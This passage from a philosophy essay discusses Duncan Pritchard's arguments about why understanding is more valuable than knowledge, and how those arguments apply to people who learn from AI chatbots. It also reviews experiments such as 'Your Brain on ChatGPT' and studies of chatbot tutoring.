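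So autonomy can explain why it is good to understand something even when an expert deserves the credit for discovering it. But this ownership has limits. As Grimm's example of the stray cigarette shows, people can feel that they see for themselves why something happened when the explanation is wrong or incomplete. For example, a beginner might be fully satisfied by the idea that the moon simply pulls the nearest water towards it, but this accounts for only one of the two high tides that many coasts have each day. The owner of the burned house also has to trust the chief that the wiring was faulty. She can see for herself how faulty wiring could start a fire, but not that it started this one.

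The argument also implies that some cases of understanding are more valuable than others. Pritchard distinguishes actively looking at something from merely having one's eyes open when it appears, because only active looking expresses a desire for the truth. People seem to receive explanations in similarly different ways. The woman who keeps questioning the expert wants to understand the tides, whereas the father may not have been wondering about his lettuces. If understanding is valuable because it expresses intellectual autonomy, the father's understanding seems to have little value of this kind.

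### Understanding and the desire for truth

Pritchard also has to explain why an inquirer who has a true answer should want understanding too, since as a veritist he holds that truth is the only epistemic good whose epistemic value doesn't derive from something else. In *Understanding and veritism*, he argues that someone who cares about the truth will not stop inquiring when they learn the correct answer from a recognised expert but can make no sense of it.

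Pritchard's argument depends on what it means to care about the truth. The philosopher Catherine Elgin objects that veritism tells people to collect as many true beliefs as possible. They could do this by adding two to a number over and over, but a difficult scientific experiment is worth more than a long list of sums. Pritchard replies in *Veritism and the Goal of Inquiry* that a person who loved the truth would never choose the sums. They would want to understand the world better, and some truths contribute much more to this than others.

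In *Truth as a Fundamental Value* (2024), Pritchard compares inquiry to making a map. A rough map of a region's main features is better than a detailed map of a single corner. He thinks understanding improves a person's grasp of the truth in a similar way. Someone who understands an answer can reconstruct why it is correct, while someone who has only taken it from an authority may be unable to. In *Veritic Desire* (2021), he describes the wish to understand the fundamental nature of reality as a refinement of a cruder desire for truth, so on his view it isn't a desire for something in addition to the truth.

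In a note to *Understanding and veritism*, Pritchard distinguishes epistemic value, which he compares to aesthetic value, from the value that knowledge or understanding may have more generally, for instance as part of a good life. Veritism is only about epistemic value, so he still needs his earlier arguments from achievement and virtue, or something like them, to show that understanding has this more general value.

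Pritchard emphasizes virtue more than achievement, though. In *Veritism and the Goal of Inquiry*, he explains what it is to value truth by describing how an intellectually virtuous person would inquire, and he traces the value of the intellectual virtues to their role in a flourishing life, as he did in his argument from autonomy.

*Truth as a Fundamental Value* suggests another reason why understanding could be valuable, because Pritchard claims there that truth has final value, as friendship and beauty do. If understanding gives a person a better grasp of something with final value, it could be valuable no matter who deserves the credit for it. But Pritchard says that knowledge also gives a person a better grasp of the truth than a lucky true belief does, so the value of understanding would differ from that of knowledge only in degree, and he originally wanted a difference in kind. He also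 says that some truths are trivial, such as how many spoons are in a kitchen cupboard. Understanding why one row of lettuces is failing may not be worth much more than knowing the number of spoons.

Other philosophers doubt that truth is the only fundamental epistemic good. In *On veritism. Pritchard's veritism*, Sosa (2021) imagines that Big Brother brainwashes people into believing the entire Encyclopaedia Britannica, every word of which is true. This seems to promote truth, but Sosa denies that it would be entirely good, even epistemically. Pritchard could answer that these people would know many facts and understand few of them. But even if the brainwashing also made them understand everything they believed, it would seem a worse way to learn than inquiring for themselves. If it is epistemically worse, truth may not be the only fundamental epistemic good. Greco argues in *Pritchard's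 Case for Veritism* (2021) that Pritchard has not made the case for his view.

A veritist can also explain the epistemic value of understanding by the true beliefs it involves, without mentioning virtue or achievement. The owner of the house believes that the wiring was faulty, that this caused the fire, and that her picture of how it did so is accurate. An electrician has a fuller picture, so the electrician's true belief that it is accurate is worth more. On this account, the value of these beliefs doesn't depend on who found the cause.

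This view has an advantage in simple cases. Suppose a six-year-old works hard to find that 207 + 86 = 293, and a mathematician takes the child's word for it. Only the child has achieved anything, but it would be odd to say the child is in a better epistemic position than the mathematician, who can easily see why the answer is right. Working it out may still be good for the child more generally.

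## What the argument implies for people who get answers from AI

Pritchard's own remarks about AI mostly concern what is good for people in general. He says little about whether someone understands a particular answer, and is more concerned with what happens to people's intellectual character when a machine does their thinking for them.

### Pritchard on technology and intellectual virtue

In *Neuromedia and the Epistemology of Education*, Pritchard (2018) imagines a technology so closely integrated with people's thinking that they often can't tell the two apart. Someone who wondered how many moons Saturn has would find the answer coming to mind like a memory. Schools would then have little reason to make pupils memorise facts or learn foreign languages. Pritchard thinks schools would still have to cultivate intellectual virtues, because people can't offload virtues to a device as they can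 knowledge and skills.

An intellectual virtue such as conscientiousness includes a desire for the truth and governs how a person uses their skills. Skill alone doesn't require that desire, since a lawyer can reason brilliantly for the prosecution without caring whether the defendant is guilty. Pritchard illustrates the difference with Sherlock Holmes and Dr Watson. A device could give Watson superb eyesight, but he still wouldn't know what to look for. At a crime scene, Watson learns that there is an open window and a revolver on the mantelpiece, while Holmes realises from these facts that somebody has faked the scene. Pritchard calls understanding active for this reason. To understand a mathematical principle, for example, a person must be able to use it as well as grasp why it is true.

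Technology can still help people develop virtues. Pritchard suggests a search tool, which he jokingly calls "Schmoogle", that would show users what good inquirers asked after the same question. Teachers would start by grading pupils on their chains of questions, and pupils with high grades would later rate other people's. But users could click through the suggested questions as passively as they now read an answer, so the tool would at best give them practice. Pritchard accepts this limit because he thinks technology can support the skills that virtue requires but can't supply the motivation.

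Pritchard sounds more worried in an interview with Aaron James, the chair of his department. Normally, he says, people become smarter by using their higher-level abilities to decide which lower-level tasks to hand over to technology. But an AI can write a whole essay, and the student then misses the reading, reasoning and arguing that develop intellectual virtue. He expects people's virtues to degrade over time, and says that AI "will make us all stupider" unless people keep doing the things that cultivate those virtues. The interview mentions his paper "Why Technology Doesn't Normally Make You Dumber, but Agentic AI Will".

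AI can threaten the virtues even though nobody can offload them, because it can do the work through which people practise them. A student who submits an AI's essay has a good essay but gets no practice in trying to get something right.

A comparison with calculators supports Pritchard's view that AI differs from earlier technology. Voinea, Porsdam Mann and colleagues point out in *The calculator analogy* (2026) that someone who splits a restaurant bill with a calculator still has to decide which numbers to add and why to divide the total. A language model can also set up the problem and interpret the result. But Pritchard's warning is about habits, so it gives no reason to think that a person loses anything by asking a chatbot a single question and accepting the answer.

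### One question, four answers

Pritchard's earlier argument is more relevant to single answers. He reached his verdicts by thinking about fire officers, instruments and human experts, and what follows applies his argument to AI. Suppose a woman asks a chatbot why the sky is blue.

- **A bare answer.** The chatbot is reliable on such questions and tells her that the air scatters sunlight. She believes it, but can't see how scattering white light could make the sky blue. Like the child who hears that faulty wiring caused the fire, she knows the cause without understanding why it has this effect.
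- **A lucky explanation.** The chatbot tells her that air scatters blue light much more than red, so that blue light reaches her eyes from every part of the sky. She follows this easily. But a fault has made the chatbot produce plausible explanations at random, and she would have been just as satisfied to hear that the sky reflects the sea. Because luck has come between her ability and her success, she has neither knowledge nor understanding.
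- **A reliable chatbot among imitations.** She gets the same explanation from a chatbot that works properly, but she picked it at random from an app store full of lookalikes that give false explanations. The luck is only in her surroundings, so on Pritchard's view she understands why the sky is blue but doesn't know why.
- **A conversation.** She uses a reliable chatbot that she had good reason to choose, and keeps asking questions until she can explain the answer in her own words. She can also work out why sunsets are red: when the sun is low, its light passes through more air, which scatters most of the blue away before the light reaches her. She has both knowledge and understanding.

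| What the user gets | Knowledge | Understanding |
|---|---|---|
| A reliable answer she can't make sense of | Yes | No |
| An explanation that is right by chance | No | No |
| An explanation from the one reliable chatbot among many lookalikes | No | Yes |
| Answers to her follow-up questions, until she can explain and use them | Yes | Yes |

Pritchard's critics would fill in parts of this table differently. Kvanvig would say that the woman with the lucky explanation understands, since she has grasped a true account of why the sky is blue. The verdict on the lookalikes is even more open to dispute. Anyone who thinks that Barney knows he is looking at a barn should say that the woman in this case knows why the sky is blue. Grimm's treatment of similar cases suggests instead that this kind of luck can rule out understanding as well as knowledge.

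Chatbots also raise a problem about luck that human experts usually don't. Voinea and colleagues explain that a language model generates text by sampling from probabilities, so it rarely gives exactly the same reply twice. If a slightly different random draw would have produced a false answer, the user's belief looks unsafe in Pritchard's sense, like the belief of the woman who concludes from the odds that her lottery ticket has lost. For a familiar question, such as why the sky is blue, the possible replies may differ only in wording, and then the user can know the answer. Replies to an obscure question may differ in substance, so a user who received and grasped the correct explanation might understand without knowing, like Pritchard's chemist, whose instrument works but could easily have malfunctioned.

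The conversation is clearly the best of the four cases, but it may not involve a strong achievement. Physicists found the explanation and the chatbot presented it, so Grimm and Whiting could say that the woman doesn't deserve most of the credit for being right. The achievement argument also has the odd implication that a user's understanding becomes less valuable as a chatbot's explanations improve, because the user has less to overcome. Pritchard's argument from intellectual autonomy avoids this implication because it rests on the fact that she wanted to see for herself why the sky is blue and took ownership of the answer.

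Even someone who can check an answer may not understand it. In the eighteenth century, Leonhard Euler conjectured that at least five fifth powers of positive whole numbers are needed to add up to another fifth power. In 1966, Leon Lander and Thomas Parkin used a computer to find a counterexample: 27⁵ + 84⁵ + 110⁵ + 133⁵ = 144⁵. Anyone with a good calculator can confirm this in a few minutes, and so can know that Euler was wrong without taking anybody's word for it. In one sense they also see why he was wrong, since these numbers break his rule, but the sum doesn't explain why four fifth powers are sometimes enough. An AI that finds a counterexample can leave its users in the same position.

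### Whether the AI's success can be the user's own

So far, the woman and the chatbot have counted as separate. According to the thesis of extended cognition, a tool becomes part of a person's thinking if it is integrated closely enough. The standard example is Otto, who has dementia and relies on a notebook the way other people rely on memory. If a chatbot can become part of someone's thinking in this way, its success in finding the right answer may also be that person's.

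Pritchard (2018), in *Extended virtue epistemology*, accepts that technology can extend what a person knows. The person doesn't need independent evidence that the device is reliable, but they have to integrate its results into the rest of their thinking and respond when those results conflict with what they see or remember. Most people who type a question into a chatbot and read the reply are using it as an instrument, so they probably don't meet these conditions. Pritchard doubts that even Otto's notebook does, because consulting it feels so different from remembering.

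Pritchard's main reply is that no amount of integration would provide intellectual virtue. He imagines a device that questions its user whenever she jumps to a conclusion. Over time she may rely on it without noticing, but this gives her only a habit of thought. To have the virtue, she must care about the truth and endorse the habit for that reason. He argues that once she does, she is using the device as an instrument, and her success is almost entirely due to her own unextended character.

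This last step is doubtful. People can also reflect on how good their memory is and decide to trust it, but that doesn't make their memory an external instrument. Pritchard's point about motivation is stronger, since a device can't care about the truth on its user's behalf. He gives the example of a child who has immediate access to a huge range of facts through technology. She knows them, but she never questions them or uses them to find anything out. He thinks an education system that produced such a child would be seriously deficient.

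The reply is about virtue, but the same objection arises for understanding. Suppose a device supplied the woman with the explanation of the blue sky, and an answer to every further question, so smoothly that she seemed to be remembering them. She could explain why the sky is blue and why sunsets are red, which is normally good evidence that someone understands. Pritchard could insist that she must still grasp how the parts of the explanation fit together. A defender of extended cognition could answer that she does, with the device carrying out part of her thinking.

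But this wouldn't help show that understanding has a value that knowledge lacks. If the device's abilities count as hers, even a bare answer is a success due to a very high level of ability, so knowledge would be a strong achievement about as often as understanding is.

Cassinadri (2024), in *ChatGPT and the Technology‑Education Tension*, criticises Pritchard's suggestion, in papers from 2014 and 2016, that technology need not weaken students' abilities if it becomes part of them. Cassinadri objects that philosophers have not agreed on when this happens, that teachers would find it hard to recognise, and that the proposal won't cover every use of ChatGPT. Pritchard had himself conceded that technology might rarely become part of a student's abilities. A further objection is that extending one ability may undermine another, or may prevent a student from developing a virtue. For example, a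 chatbot might improve a student's prose while making the student less careful about whether it is true. By 2018 Pritchard was warning against extending knowledge without also developing virtue, so this objection applies mainly to his earlier papers.

Cassinadri prefers to ask what a tool does in a particular task. A satnav replaces a driver's sense of direction if they follow it passively, but they still use that sense if they compare its directions with landmarks they remember. Students could ask ChatGPT for examples of a concept and then explain which ones are wrong. They wouldn't have to invent the examples, but they would still need to understand the concept. This question is more useful to a teacher than a theory of where a student's mind ends, because the teacher can see which part of the work the student is doing.

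Closer integration may also make Pritchard's worry more serious. *Extended Cognition and the AI Challenge to Higher Education*, an abstract for a talk in April 2026, predicts that students will come to find AI as natural to use as their own memory or reasoning, and will then be less inclined to develop abilities in which the AI often outperforms them.

### Whether a chatbot can teach understanding

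In the conversation about the sky, the chatbot was a good teacher. Malfatti (2025), in *ChatGPT, Education, and Understanding*, asks whether a chatbot can be one. Malfatti assumes that understanding something depends on knowing an explanation of it and also on how well a person's beliefs fit together. A good teacher therefore has to see things from the student's point of view, notice which assumptions are causing trouble, and care about how well the student understands. If understanding only meant knowing an explanation, any accurate chatbot could be a good teacher.

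Malfatti tried this out on ChatGPT 4.0 by telling it about a flock of wild flamingos at Lake Constance and adding "Weird, right?" She hadn't asked for an explanation, but the chatbot offered several, including an unusual migration and an escape from a zoo. When she claimed that the earth is flat, it described the scientific consensus and encouraged her to examine the evidence. She concludes that ChatGPT can behave just as a caring teacher would but can't care about its users, because it only predicts suitable responses.

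It isn't obvious why a chatbot's lack of care should prevent anyone from understanding. Malfatti argues that teachers who care are more dependable, since they won't start teaching falsehoods if somebody pays them to. But a student who gets dependable help from a chatbot seems no worse off for the chatbot's not caring. Malfatti accepts something similar about sincerity: Stella, the creationist who teaches evolution well, is a good teacher although she doesn't believe what she teaches.

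Accuracy is a more serious concern. Malfatti was impressed by how well the chatbot adapted its explanation for a four-year-old, but the explanation included the suggestion that the flamingos might have wanted to see the beautiful lake and say hello. On Pritchard's view, a child could easily follow this and still not understand why the flamingos were there, because understanding requires a true explanation. Malfatti also judged the replies herself and did not test whether people understood more after reading them.

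### Experiments on learning with AI

Researchers can test whether people who use AI learn or remember less, but they can't determine from the results whether understanding has final value, that is, whether it is valuable for its own sake and not only for its uses.

*Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues, 2025) reports the experiment closest to Pritchard's essay example. Its 54 participants wrote short essays in three groups of 18, using ChatGPT, a search engine or no tools. Each person took part in three sessions and had 20 minutes for each essay. After the first session, 15 of the 18 ChatGPT users struggled to quote anything from their own essay, and none of the 18 quoted it correctly. In each of the other groups, all but two or three people quoted correctly. Recordings of the brain's electrical activity also showed the weakest connectivity in the ChatGPT group.

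The difference in quoting was much smaller in the second session, when participants knew the question was coming. Four ChatGPT users failed to quote correctly, compared with two in each of the other groups. This suggests that many ChatGPT users could remember their sentences when they had a reason to.

Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*, calculate that a study of this design would need about 159 participants, and add that weaker connectivity doesn't necessarily mean that people were thinking less. They also doubt that quoting one sentence is a good measure of learning, and think it is more relevant whether people understood what they had written. The interviewers did ask participants to summarise their main arguments, which would have been a better test of understanding, but Stanković and colleagues note that the original paper doesn't report the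 results.

Experiments on learning mathematics suggest that the kind of help matters. For *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, Pardos and Bhandari (2024) gave 274 people algebra or statistics problems with hints from ChatGPT, hints from human tutors or no hints. Only the people with ChatGPT's hints learned significantly more than those without hints, but the difference between the ChatGPT and tutor groups was not significant.

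In a field experiment in high school mathematics, Bastani and colleagues compared a plain chatbot with one that gave hints. According to a summary in *An ODeL-based teacher professional development framework for teacher-facilitated human–AI collaboration*, students with unrestricted access to the plain chatbot, which was based on GPT-4, did better while practising but worse when they later worked without it. The version with safeguards to support learning largely avoided this harm. The students with the plain chatbot may have been like the woman who gets a bare answer about the sky. But they may have done worse because they had less practice solving problems, so the result doesn't show that they lacked understanding in Pritchard's sense.

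His prediction that people's intellectual virtues will degrade is harder to test. Voinea and colleagues review four meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies, and report that students who use language models tend to do better on measures of achievement and knowledge. The analyses also tend to show moderate positive effects on learners' autonomy, although in one of them the effects on autonomy and agency were smaller and more fragile than those on knowledge and skills. These results don't support the prediction, but they are only weak evidence against it, because most of the studies lasted only a few weeks and did not follow up with the students afterwards.
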